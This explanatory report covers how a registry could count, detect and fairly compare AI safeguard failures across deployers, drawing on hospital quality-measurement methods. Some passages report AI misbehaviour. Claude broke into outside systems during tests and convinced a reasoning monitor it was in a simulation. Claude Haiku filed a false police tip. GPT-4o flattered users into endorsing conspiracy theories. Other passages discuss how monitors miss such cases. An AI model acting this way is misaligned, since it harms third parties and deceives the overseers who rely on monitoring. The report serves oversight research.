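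Automatic checks would catch some mistakes, such as TikTok's use of country codes in place of language codes. Trujillo and colleagues (2026) recommend such checks, along with more explicit definitions of terms such as "automated". But software cannot easily tell whether an entry is informative. In *Record Sufficiency* (2026), Brandes introduced 164 defects, one at a time, into three synthetic decision records. The format's automatic check caught every missing required field but no other defect, and it accepted a record whose main fields were empty. Brandes also examined 25 real statements from the EU database, each from a different platform. In 18, no free text explained why the content broke the rule.

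A safeguard registry could look for differences in interpretation before they affect the data. Each new member could code the same 50 worked examples, including a timeout and an agent that retries a blocked action, and the steward could compare the answers. The EU's discrepancies were discovered because platforms reported the same actions twice, so the steward should also check members' counts against a separate source, such as billing records for the same period.

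### How much to record, and who should do it

A long form would give more information about why failures happened but take longer to complete. If the hypothetical bank's form were as long as the one used by the surgical registry NSQIP, completing its 312 records a month would take more than two full-time reviewers. A dozen compulsory fields, mostly filled in by software, would be more realistic, and companies could add detail for serious failures.

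Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, propose a similar division of labour for hospitals that review failures of medical AI. Clinicians record what happened, what the AI produced and what a safe answer would have been. Investigators later add technical details such as the model's version and settings. If the logs are missing, reviewers go ahead and list the gap as a weakness to fix.

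Logs record times, versions and permissions better than people do, but someone has to judge whether a message was harmful. A language model could do some of this judging. In a MedLog trial in San Diego, a model answered the same questions about patients' notes several times, and its answers agreed with one another 95.4% of the time. Agreement was 98.9% on whether a patient had refused treatment, which the notes usually state, but 86.4% on whether there was an infection, which takes interpretation. These figures measure consistency, not accuracy, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. A registry that used a model would need people to check a sample of its judgements.

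Fixed categories make it easier to compare one year with the next, but they go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a list of AI methods drawn up before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would put most current incidents under "other". Revising the list often, however, breaks comparisons over time. A reasonable compromise is to fix a few broad outcomes, such as "failure" and "false block", and let the steward revise the subcategories once a year. A growing share of "other" would be a sign that the list needs revision, but it could also mean that members haven't finished matching their own categories to it. In the EU database's first 100 days, every keyword YouTube gave was "other", and it explained that it had not yet matched its own categories to the database's.

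### When reviewers disagree

Suppose two reviewers separately judge the same 200 records, with these invented results.

| | Reviewer B: failure | Reviewer B: no failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A: failure** | 20 | 10 |
| **Reviewer A: no failure** | 10 | 160 |

They agree on 180 of the 200 records, or 90%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because both reviewers say "no failure" most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

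κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Each reviewer calls 15% of the records failures. If they did so at random, they would agree on 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 74.5% of the records. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

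The correction matters most when failures are rare, as they will be in a random sample of ordinary exposures. Suppose both reviewers flag the same two records as failures, and each flags nine others that the other reviewer passes. They agree on 182 of 200 records, or 91%, which is slightly higher than before. But kappa is only 0.13, because they agree on just two of the 20 records that either reviewer flagged.

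The failure rate depends on how a company settles such disagreements. In the first example, the rate among the 200 records is 10% if both reviewers must call a record a failure for it to count, and 20% if one is enough. Two companies with identical filters could therefore report failure rates that differ by a factor of two.

Mui and colleagues report that two clinicians agreed on all 20 classifications, four for each of five cases. This is weak evidence that reviewers at different companies would agree, because the cases were illustrations, the reviewers' initials match those of two of the paper's authors, and the paper gives no kappa. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs testing with other reviewers and institutions.

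A panel can settle the remaining disputes. The steward would remove the company's name and the two reviewers' verdicts, then give the evidence to three people with no stake in the result. They would vote, write down their reason and add the case to the registry's manual as a precedent. If the evidence were too thin, they could choose "undetermined", and the steward would publish the failure rate with and without those cases. The steward should keep the original verdicts on file, because a kappa calculated after every dispute had been resolved would always be 1.

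Mui and colleagues recommend that a hospital's panel be independent of the AI's developers and vendors, and have the authority to assign repairs and check that they are done. A registry's panel could not order a bank to change its filter, so the bank would need its own group to act on the panel's findings.

### When a definition changes

Any revision of the manual can create a false trend. Suppose that in June the registry counts a filter failure only when a harmful message gets through. The invented bank has 12 failures in 120,000 messages, or 10 per 100,000. From July the registry also counts every message the filter did not check. The bank again receives 120,000 messages that month. Nine harmful ones get through and the filter times out on 57, which makes 66 failures, or 55 per 100,000. The bank's failure rate seems to have risen more than fivefold.

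In fact, the filter did better in July by either definition. Under the old one, the rate fell from 10 to 7.5 per 100,000. Under the new one, which adds 60 timeouts to June's count, it fell from 60 to 55. The steward can recalculate June's rate only because the bank reported timeouts and harmful messages separately instead of as a single total for "failures".

Each record needs to include the version number of the definitions it follows, just as every MedLog header must include its MedLog version. When a definition changes, members should apply both the old and new versions for a few months, at least to the random sample, so that the steward can measure how much of any change in the results comes from the new wording.

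A change to the safeguard itself needs a separate entry. In Bern, MedLog showed that 16.5% of BEACON's alarms sounded in the first hour after a patient's admission, when doctors were already paying close attention. The hospital stopped sending doctors those alarms. Anyone who later saw alarms fall by about a sixth would need the date of that decision to avoid mistaking the drop for an improvement in patients' health.

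Some old records will lack the detail that a new definition requires. Reviewers can recode a random sample of them if the company has kept the evidence. If it hasn't, the steward should show a break in the graph's line at the date the definition changed.

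## Finding the failures a deployer did not notice

Even a well-designed record contains only the failures that someone noticed. A deployer that looks harder for failures will record more of them, and may then rank below a rival with worse safeguards.

In an invented example, deployer A records 40 failures per 100,000 exposures and deployer B records 15, so A seems to have the worse safeguard. But A notices 80% of its failures and B notices only 20%. These percentages are their detection sensitivities, and dividing each recorded rate by them gives the true rate:

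A: 40 / 0.80 = 50 failures per 100,000

B: 15 / 0.20 = 75 failures per 100,000

If the two companies face similar requests, B's safeguard fails 1.5 times as often as A's. If B looked for failures as hard as A does, its recorded rate would rise from 15 to 60 with no change in the safeguard. B doesn't know about most of its failures, and for the same reason it probably doesn't know its own detection sensitivity. Deliberately hiding failures would be a separate problem.

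### Hospitals that scan more find more blood clots

Researchers call this distortion surveillance bias, and some of the best evidence for it comes from surgery. Blood clots in the veins are a dangerous complication, but many cause no symptoms, so the number a hospital records depends partly on how often it scans for them. *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) covers 954,926 hospital stays by Medicare patients who had one of 11 major operations at 2,786 US hospitals. It sorts the hospitals into four groups by how often they scanned for clots. From the lowest group to the highest, the average scanning rate rose from 32 to 167 per 1,000 patients, and the risk-adjusted rate of recorded clots rose from 5.0 to 13.5 per 1,000.

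Hospitals with the highest scores for size, accreditations and quality programmes recorded more clots than those with the lowest scores (6.4 against 4.8 per 1,000 patients), even though they gave the recommended treatment against clots slightly more often (95.5% against 93.3%). Such figures can lose a hospital money or damage its reputation. Medical Xpress (2015) describes a study in which 67% of the hospitals with the top quality score received a penalty, compared with 13% of those with the bottom score. The researchers suggested surveillance bias as one explanation.

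A hospital might also scan more because its patients develop more clots. Scheduled scans avoid this problem because every patient gets one, whether or not a doctor suspects a clot. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury* reviews studies of patients with serious head injuries. Where doctors scanned only on suspicion, 5.5% of patients had a recorded clot, compared with 15.1% in a study that scanned patients on the seventh day and 20.7% in one that scanned them twice a week. There was only one study of each schedule, and their patients may have differed, but a threefold or fourfold gap is hard to explain without surveillance bias.

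Counts of serious events may depend less on how hard people look for them. *Risk of Clinically Relevant Venous Thromboembolism in Critically Ill Patients With COVID-19* compared 16 studies that reported how many patients had a scan for clots in the lungs. The share scanned accounted for 69% of the variation in recorded clots of any size, but had no significant relationship with the number of larger clots. Sixteen studies could easily miss a moderate relationship. Still, the same is probably true of AI agents, because someone will usually notice a deleted database, while an agent reading a file it didn't need may leave only a line in a log. A registry could therefore compare members' serious failures with more confidence than their minor ones.

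A more thorough search for failures can also record some that never happened. In *Impact of Measurement Error and Differential Misclassification on Assessments of Hospital-Based Surgical Quality*, Etzioni, Elliot and colleagues (2026) simulated hospitals that differed in their true complication rates, in the share of complications they recorded, and in how many false ones they recorded. An excellent hospital, with two-thirds of the average complication rate, had a 65% chance of being identified as excellent if it recorded 70% of its complications and few false ones. That chance fell to zero if it recorded 90% of its complications and many false ones. These comparisons changed both kinds of error at once, so they do not show the effect of a difference in detection sensitivity alone.

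### How AI failures come to light

AI companies sometimes find failures only because something outside their routine prompts them to look. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed its cybersecurity tests after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and found the first three cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems. Without that review, Anthropic could have honestly reported no such cases. In August, while gathering transcripts for the outside evaluator METR, Anthropic found a set that the review had missed, which contained a fourth case from January 2026.

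On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, saying it might have information about a case. The model was working on an internal exercise that involved inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic detected the tip in late September, about two months later. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

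The police had not noticed the false tip either. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that they found it in the website's records only after Anthropic called. It had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The spam filter prevented harm, but it also removed the chance that a detective would trace the tip to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact, which also made it unlikely that anyone outside the company would report them.

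A registry that closed its July figures at the end of August would have missed the false tip. If it never closed them, older records would tend to look worse than newer ones, because people have had longer to find failures in them. The steward could instead count only failures found within a fixed time, much as the surgical registry NSQIP counts complications within 30 days of surgery. A 90-day limit would have included the false tip.

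In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. People, such as engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. The AI services also had less varied monitoring, with about 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors caught, compared with 74 in the other services. This may be partly because 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview.

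The remaining 61.7% is a share of the incidents Microsoft knew about, so it does not measure the monitors' detection sensitivity. It excludes incidents that nobody found, and people may have reported some incidents shortly before a monitor would have caught them. Most of the incidents were ordinary faults such as slow service or failed installations, and malfunctioning content filters accounted for only 3.8% of the serious incidents studied in depth. The study is good evidence that automated monitoring misses incidents in AI services, but it cannot show how often safeguards fail unnoticed.

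### Planting known cases

One way to measure detection sensitivity is to plant a known number of failures and count how many the deployer records. Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands tested the safeguards themselves, because it measured whether people or its classifier would stop the commands. To test detection, each planted case has to begin after the safeguard has failed.

The steward could prepare 50 harmless records for the invented bank whose AI agent proposes refunds, each made to look like something the message filter should have blocked. The bank would insert them after the filter, with a hidden mark that keeps them from moving money or entering the real failure count. If the bank's clerks, monitors and reviewers together report ten of the 50, its detection sensitivity is about 20%.

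The estimate is accurate only if the deployer catches planted failures at about the same rate as real ones. People tend to plant what they already know how to recognise, so planted cases will often be too easy to detect. Suppose deployer B catches 60% of planted cases but only 20% of its real failures. Dividing its 15 recorded failures by 0.60 gives an estimate of 25 per 100,000 when the true rate is 75, and B again appears better than A. Staff who learn to spot the planted cases would cause the same error, so few people at the company should know which ones they are.

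Replaying real failures makes test cases more realistic. Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught three of its four break-ins. Its new live monitors caught this behaviour reliably, and the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three. A separate monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the event would have missed the most worrying case, because it accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. An invented test case might not have included such a persuasive but mistaken argument.

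However, detecting two out of three failures is compatible with a true detection rate from about 9% to 99%. Replays also use failures that somebody found, which are probably easier to detect than the rest. A registry could reduce the small-sample problem by pooling its members' past failures into a shared test set, with the confidential details removed.

### Auditing what nobody flagged

Reviewers can also examine a random sample of the exposures that raised no alarm. Unlike planted cases, these contain whatever failures actually occurred, including kinds nobody thought to test for.

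Missed failures are hard to find because they are rare. Deployer B misses 60 failures per 100,000 exposures, so a random sample of 1,000 exposures would contain 0.6 of them on average and has about a 55% chance of containing none. If reviewers found none, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 300 per 100,000, which is too high to be useful. They would have to read nearly 17,000 exposures to expect ten missed failures.

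Reviewers' mistakes matter more when failures are this rare. If reviewers wrongly call one harmless exposure in 1,000 a failure, they will find about ten real failures and 17 false ones in those 17,000 exposures. A second reviewer should therefore check every apparent failure. This won't catch failures the first reviewer missed, or those that leave no trace in the log, such as harm a user does later with a chatbot's answer.

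An audit needs fewer reviews if it samples risky exposures more heavily. Suppose an automatic screen flags 2,000 of B's 100,000 exposures as suspicious, and these contain 48 of the 60 missed failures. Reviewing half of the 2,000 would find about 24 failures, enough for a reasonable estimate of the 48. But the other 98,000 exposures still contain 12 failures, and a sample of 1,000 of those exposures would probably include none. The audit would establish that B misses at least several dozen failures, but it would not put a useful upper limit on the total.

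Anthropic's wider search for break-ins was similar in that Claude reviewed only the transcripts an automatic first stage had flagged. The search found all four known cases again, which is encouraging. But a search that caught only half of such cases would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic may have designed this one with the known cases in mind. Reading a random sample of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first stage set aside would help check for missed cases. Even that would not find cases whose logs are outside the pool, which is why Anthropic's first scan missed the fourth case.

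### Comparing two ways of finding failures

A deployer with two separate ways of finding failures can estimate how many both of them missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch carries the mark.

Suppose a company's automated checks detect 60 failures in a month and its users report 30, of which 12 are also among the 60. The automated checks therefore caught 12 of the 30 failures that users reported, or 40%. If they catch 40% of all failures, the 60 they detected imply a total of

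60 × 30 / 12 = 150.

The company knows of 60 + 30 − 12 = 78 separate failures, so about 72 of the estimated 150 remain undiscovered. Because only 12 failures appear in both sets, the total could range from roughly 100 to 200 through chance alone.

The method assumes the two channels are independent, meaning that a failure users report is no more likely than any other to trigger an automated alarm. This will often be false, because some failures are glaring and others are subtle. In the next invented example, each channel is three times as likely to find a glaring failure as a subtle one.

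| | Glaring | Subtle | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True failures | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Automated detections | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| User reports | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Found by both | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Estimated total | 50 | 150 | 150 |

The last column has the same 60, 30 and 12 as before, so it gives the same estimate of 150, but the true number is 200. The glaring failures increase the overlap, which makes both channels look more thorough than they are. Estimating the two groups separately gives the right total of 200, so the record should include features that affect how easy a failure is to notice. There will always be some differences that nobody recorded.

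Dependence can also push the estimate up. Suppose there are 150 failures, and users would have reported 12 of the 60 that the automated checks caught. If the company fixes nine of the 12 before users see them, user reports fall from 30 to 21 and the overlap falls to three. The estimate becomes 60 × 21 / 3 = 420, nearly three times the true number. A clerical error has a similar effect. If staff miss two of the original 12 matches between user reports and automated detections, the overlap falls to ten and the estimate rises from 150 to 180.

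Most registries could expect glaring failures to dominate, in which case 150 would be closer to a minimum than a best guess. To help test that expectation, the steward could add a third channel, such as a random audit, and compare the share of audited failures that the automated checks had caught with the 40% suggested by the user reports. Both the estimate and the test require members to record every channel that found a failure. If they record only the first, as seems to be the case in the Microsoft figures, the overlap can't be measured.

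### What users report

User reports are valuable because people notice problems that monitors are not designed to detect. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users complained that it had become so agreeable that it endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, point out that this problem affected almost everyone and made for entertaining posts. A fault that affects only a small group, or is dull to read about, could go unnoticed on social media. They therefore propose permanent channels for collecting individual reports and looking for patterns in them.

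Such reports can come from a small share of users. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied one AI scribe, a program that listens to medical appointments and drafts the doctor's notes, in a large US hospital system. Doctors could comment on each note inside the app. Over 16 months, 470 doctors used the scribe for 50,123 appointments and commented on 467 of them (0.93%). All the comments came from 55 doctors, one of whom wrote 151.

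Of the safety-related comments, 18.5% concerned medicines, including wrong names and doses. But 0.93% is not the scribe's error rate, because some comments were about formatting and the researchers warn that doctors may correct a mistake without reporting it. The most frequent complaints may also not be the most frequent errors. About 17% of the safety-related comments concerned sleep medicine, apparently because one sleep specialist commented a great deal. A hospital could find some of the unreported errors by comparing the scribe's drafts with the versions that doctors signed.

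Whether a customer reports a safeguard failure depends largely on whom it hurts. Customers have reason to complain when a filter blocks a legitimate request or an agent deletes their files, but not when a chatbot gives them the dangerous instructions they wanted. User reports are therefore a poor second channel for estimating successful misuse, which would almost never appear in them. The victims of misuse may not be customers, and may not know that an AI system was involved. Yet Sidhu and colleagues observe that some harms are too diffuse for developers or deployers to detect, and are discovered only when the people affected report them. A registry would need to accept reports from outsiders as well as from its members' customers.

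### Ranking members when detection is uncertain

Correcting the recorded rates may not settle which deployer is better, because the sensitivities are also estimates. Suppose A and B each receive 20 planted cases, and A catches 16 while B catches four. Even if their recorded rates were exact and the planted cases were perfectly realistic, the 95% interval for the true rate would be about 44 to 68 failures per 100,000 for A and 36 to 186 for B. These intervals overlap too much for the steward to rank the two with any confidence. With 200 planted cases each and the same success rates, the intervals would narrow to 47–54 and 57–100, and A would clearly have the lower failure rate.

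The steward could therefore refuse to rank any member whose detection sensitivity it has not measured well enough, as NSQIP withholds comparison scores from hospitals that do badly in its audits. It should publish the recorded rate, the sensitivity and the corrected rate together, so that a company that improves its monitoring can show why its recorded failures rose. New members may need a period without ranking. *Beyond the operating room*, a review of infections after bowel surgery, notes that recorded infection rates can rise artificially when hospitals get better at finding cases, and that this effect tends to fade.

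## Comparing deployers whose users and risks differ

Even if every deployer noticed all its failures, a ranking could be unfair, because some deployers face much harder requests than others. Variation between deployers beyond what chance would produce is called heterogeneity. Some of it comes from a deployer's circumstances and some from its safeguards, and a registry has to separate the two.

### Why the same filter fails more often in some places

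Suppose a bank and a tutoring service buy the same filter. The tutoring service's users are teenagers, whose slang the filter may misread. They ask for help with chemistry homework, where a dangerous question can look much like an ordinary one. Thieves have more to gain from fooling the bank's agent, which is also allowed to open attachments that may contain hidden instructions. The two companies may run different versions of the model behind the filter, and the bank may have set its filter to block less to avoid annoying customers.

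A fair comparison adjusts for a deployer's case mix, meaning its users, tasks and threats, because these are largely outside its control. It does not adjust for the filter's settings or the agent's permissions, which the deployer chooses. If the registry compared the bank only with companies that had chosen equally lax settings, the bank would look average and the results would hide the effect of those settings. Whether to adjust for the model depends on the question. Someone choosing a filter would want to, but a customer who wants to know how safe the bank's assistant is would not.

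### One sepsis alarm, many hospitals

Hospitals have seen how much a single AI tool's performance can vary. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US maker of electronic health records, released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. A common measure of such models is the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher risk score than one who does not. It is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for a coin toss. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) collected 11 results from outside evaluations, which ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

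Different definitions of sepsis may explain part of the gap. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports one evaluator's objection that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes alone. But scores also ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in a single study. According to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish in people who are already very sick.

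Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. It beat the old version at all four, but its performance scores still ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have needed to alert at a risk score of 14 out of 100, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. Michigan would have missed more cases if it had used Emory's threshold.

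Some of the variation came from hospital routines. In a patient's first hour, the model gives no reliable score without a blood count, and hospitals differ in how quickly they get one. Wong and colleagues therefore had to exclude 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases but only 10% of Emory's. The hospitals' ranking also depended on what counted as one exposure. The model's performance was 0.90 at Emory and 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University when each visit counted once, but 0.76 and 0.79 when each risk score counted separately.

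### Adjusting for the mix of requests

In another invented example, deployers A and B each handle 100,000 requests a month and notice all their failures. Across the registry, filters fail on 1 in 10,000 low-risk requests and 20 in 10,000 high-risk ones. Multiplying each rate by the number of requests a deployer handles at that risk level, then adding the two results, gives the number of failures an average member would have had with the same mix of requests.

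| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk requests | 90,000 | 20,000 |
| High-risk requests | 10,000 | 80,000 |
| Recorded failures | 35 | 130 |
| Expected failures | 9 + 20 = 29 | 2 + 160 = 162 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.21 | 0.80 |

B's crude failure rate is 13 per 10,000, almost four times A's 3.5. But B does better after adjustment, with 20% fewer failures than expected, compared with 21% more for A.

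A real registry would use more than two risk classes. It could fit a statistical model that predicts each request's chance of failure from features such as the task, the language and the type of user, then add up those chances to get the expected number of failures.

The choice of adjustment model can greatly change how a member ranks. *Hospital-onset bacteremia and fungemia*, a study of bloodstream infections at 267 hospitals, compared a simple adjustment with a more complex one. One hospital's crude infection rate was around the 95th percentile, among the worst. The simple adjustment moved it to between the 56th and 60th percentiles, and the complex one to between the 41st and 45th. The steward should therefore choose a model before seeing how it would rank the members.

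### How much could be luck?

A funnel plot shows each deployer's ratio against its expected number of failures, with limits that mark how far chance alone could plausibly move the ratio. The limits narrow as the expected number grows, which gives the plot its funnel shape. If failures are independent, the 95% limits are approximately

1 ± 1.96 / √E

where E is the expected number of failures. For A, with 29 expected, the limits are 0.64 and 1.36, so its ratio of 1.21 is within chance. For B, with 162 expected, they are 0.85 and 1.15. B's ratio of 0.80 falls outside them, which is evidence that B did better than an average member would have.

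That evidence is only moderately strong. Among 100 deployers with exactly average filters, about five would fall outside the 95% limits by chance. Many registries use 99.8% limits because a false accusation can seriously harm a hospital. At 99.8%, B's limits would be 0.76 and 1.24, and its ratio would fall inside them. The percentage should be the same for everyone, but Alcalde-Herraiz and Prieto-Alhambra note that European device registries define outliers inconsistently.

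The limits are also too narrow if the members differ in ways the adjustment has missed. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* applies a correction for this to data from 41 hospitals, whose results varied 4.39 times as much as chance would predict. The correction reduced the number of outliers from several to two, one worse than expected and one better. The same correction would widen B's 95% limits to 0.68 and 1.32.

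Widening the limits protects deployers whose case mix the registry has measured badly, but also those whose safeguards really are worse. Termorshuizen, Brinkman and colleagues (2026), in *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as 'in control'*, looked for such differences in 11 years of data from 88 Dutch intensive care units. They kept only the years in which a unit's death ratio was within the 95% limits, then compared equally ill patients at randomly chosen pairs of units. In half of the pairs, the odds of death were at least 13% higher at the worse unit. Some units had high ratios year after year without ever crossing the 99.8% limits. A registry that looked at each year separately would have missed this pattern, so registries should also plot each member's results over several years.

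### Why the ratios do not rank A against B

The totals of 35 and 130 failures are not enough to conclude that B's filter is better than A's. The next table breaks them down to show why.

| | A | B | Whole registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk failures | 19 in 90,000 | 4 in 20,000 | |
| Rate per 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1 |
| High-risk failures | 16 in 10,000 | 126 in 80,000 | |
| Rate per 10,000 | 16 | 15.8 | 20 |

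The two filters perform almost identically. Both fail about twice as often as average on low-risk requests and about a fifth less often than average on high-risk ones. A has the worse ratio because it handles far more low-risk requests, on which both filters do worse than average. Each ratio compares a deployer with an average member handling the same requests, and A and B handle different requests, so the ratios don't show which filter is better.

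*Direct risk standardisation* (Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell, 2013) gives a similar example in which two hospitals with identical death rates in every risk group score 105 and 112, where 100 is average. The statistician Udny Yule warned of this problem in 1934, as *Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?* (Roessler, Schmitt and Schoffer, 2021) points out. Comparing ratios is safe if each deployer's failure rate differs from the pooled rate by a constant factor across risk classes, for example if it is 20% higher in every class. Roessler and colleagues also prove that without this condition, a hospital can do at least as well as another for every group of patients, and better for some, yet get a worse ratio.

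The alternative is direct standardisation, which applies each deployer's own failure rates to one common mix of requests. If that mix were half low-risk and half high-risk, A would have 9.1 failures per 10,000 requests and B would have 8.9, which correctly shows almost no difference. But this method requires a reliable rate for every class. A's high-risk rate is based on only 16 failures, and a deployer with no high-risk requests has no high-risk rate to apply.

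With many classes, such gaps are unavoidable. Nicholl and colleagues used a model with more than 5,000 combinations of patient characteristics on about six million admissions to 146 English hospitals, and every hospital had some combinations with no patients. They therefore predicted each patient's risk, sorted the patients into about ten to 20 bands of similar risk, and standardised across the bands. The results closely matched the ordinary observed-to-expected ratios, so the flaw in those ratios may matter little when members are fairly similar. A tutoring service and a bank probably differ more than general hospitals do, so a safeguard registry should check both methods before it ranks anyone.

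A very large member also distorts comparisons because its own results strongly affect the average used to judge every member. Suppose one company supplies half of all exposures, and every member has the same case mix and a failure rate of 10 per 10,000. If the large company's rate doubles to 20, the pooled rate rises to 15. The company's ratio rises only to 1.33, while everyone else's falls to 0.67 although their filters haven't changed. Using the previous year's pooled rates as a fixed standard would avoid this.

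### Small deployers and extreme results

Deployer C is much smaller than A and B. It expected two failures last month and recorded five, so its ratio is 2.5. An average filter would do at least this badly about one month in 20, so a registry with many small members will have several of them at the bottom of its table every month, and others at the top with no failures.

Shrinkage corrects for this by pulling each estimate towards the average, and pulls hardest where there is least data. One standard version adds the same number, k, to the observed and expected failures:

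shrunken ratio = (O + k) / (E + k)

The registry sets k from how much its members' true ratios seem to vary. If their standard deviation is about 0.32, k is 1/0.32², or about 10. C's ratio then falls from 2.5 to 15/12, or 1.25. A's falls from 1.21 to 1.15, and B's rises only from 0.80 to 0.81. If the true ratios varied less, k would be larger and the registry would pull every ratio closer to the average.

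The shrunken figure usually predicts future results better. *Development and validation of risk-adjusted quality indicators for the long-term outcome*, a study of sepsis care in German hospitals, cites earlier research in which shrunken estimates predicted hospitals' future performance better than conventional ones. The shrunken figure is therefore useful to a customer choosing between deployers, who cares more about future failures than past ones.

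Shrinkage can also hide a small deployer with a terrible filter. *A Combined Measure of Procedural Volume and Outcome to Assess Hospital Quality* reports that when researchers apply a method of this kind to Dutch bowel cancer surgery, every hospital comes out as average. The steward should therefore publish C's raw count beside its shrunken ratio. Rather than wait years for enough failures, the steward could also ask C to plant test cases or audit more exposures.

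Sometimes the registry should not rank its members at all. *Reproducibility of Hospital Rankings* found that when US hospitals were sorted into ten equal groups by their results, 70% changed group between two reporting periods, even though the periods overlapped. Real changes in care are unlikely to explain so much movement. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Quality Indicators*, a study of Dutch breast cancer care, uses a measure called rankability to anticipate this problem:

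rankability = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ² is the variance of the hospitals' true results and s² is the typical variance due to chance. Rankability below 50% counts as low, because chance then accounts for most of the differences between hospitals.

### What a new deployer should expect

A company thinking of buying a filter has no failures of its own to analyse. It could look up the filter's average miss rate across the registry, but it also needs to know how far its own rate might be from that average.

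Random-effects pooling allows for this by assuming that each deployer has its own true miss rate and that these rates vary around an average with standard deviation τ. It weights each deployer's result by 1/(s² + τ²), where s is the standard error of that result. Suppose τ is 5 percentage points, and the standard error is 0.1 points for a large deployer and 3 points for a small one. If the registry assumed one true rate for all deployers, the large deployer's result would get 900 times the weight of the small one's. With random effects, it gets only about 1.4 times the weight, because even a perfect measurement of one deployer reveals little about the others.

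Suppose ten deployers have measured the filter's miss rate precisely. The average is 20%, and τ is again 5 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 17% to 23%. A buyer that can tolerate a 25% miss rate might find this reassuring, but the interval covers only the average deployer. The buyer needs a prediction interval, which estimates the range in which a new deployer's true rate is likely to fall:

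average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the average, and t is a multiplier that depends on the number of deployers (2.31 for ten). The result is about 8% to 32%, so the buyer could easily exceed its limit. With 100 deployers, the confidence interval would shrink to 19–21%, but the prediction interval would still be 10–30% because the deployers would differ from one another as much as before.

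The average score for Epic's first sepsis model hides wide variation. Patel and colleagues estimate the average at 0.65, with a confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70, but their 11 results imply a prediction interval of about 0.50 to 0.80. A hospital about to install the model could therefore have expected anything from chance performance to roughly what Epic had advertised. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside evaluations with scores from 0.47 to 0.83, a slightly wider range.

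Even this interval may be too narrow, because nine of the 11 results came from one study and the other two from the University of Michigan. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, warn that a 95% prediction interval contains 95% of true results only on average over many analyses. With few sites, a particular interval may contain nearly all the true results or far fewer. The formula also assumes that new deployers resemble those already in the registry, so a hospital buying the filter could not rely on an interval based on ten banks.

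### Noticing when one deployer changes

A deployer that relies on a monthly ratio will be slow to discover that a software update has broken a filter. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* (Cordier, Prieur and colleagues, 2024) describes two charts that track a surgeon's results after each operation. A deployer could use them to track requests one at a time.

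The simpler chart keeps a running total of observed minus expected failures. Each failure moves the line up by almost one, and each success moves it down by the failure risk predicted for that request. The chart is easy to read, but a good period can hide a bad one. If a deployer has 20 fewer failures than expected by the end of April and a faulty update causes 15 extra in May, the line is still below zero.

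A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart avoids this because its score cannot fall below zero, so a deployer's earlier good results cannot offset later failures. In a chart designed to detect a doubling of rare failures, each failure adds about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) and each request subtracts roughly its predicted risk. While the filter performs as expected, the subtractions outweigh the additions and the score stays low. If failures double, the score climbs until it crosses a control limit and sets off an alarm.

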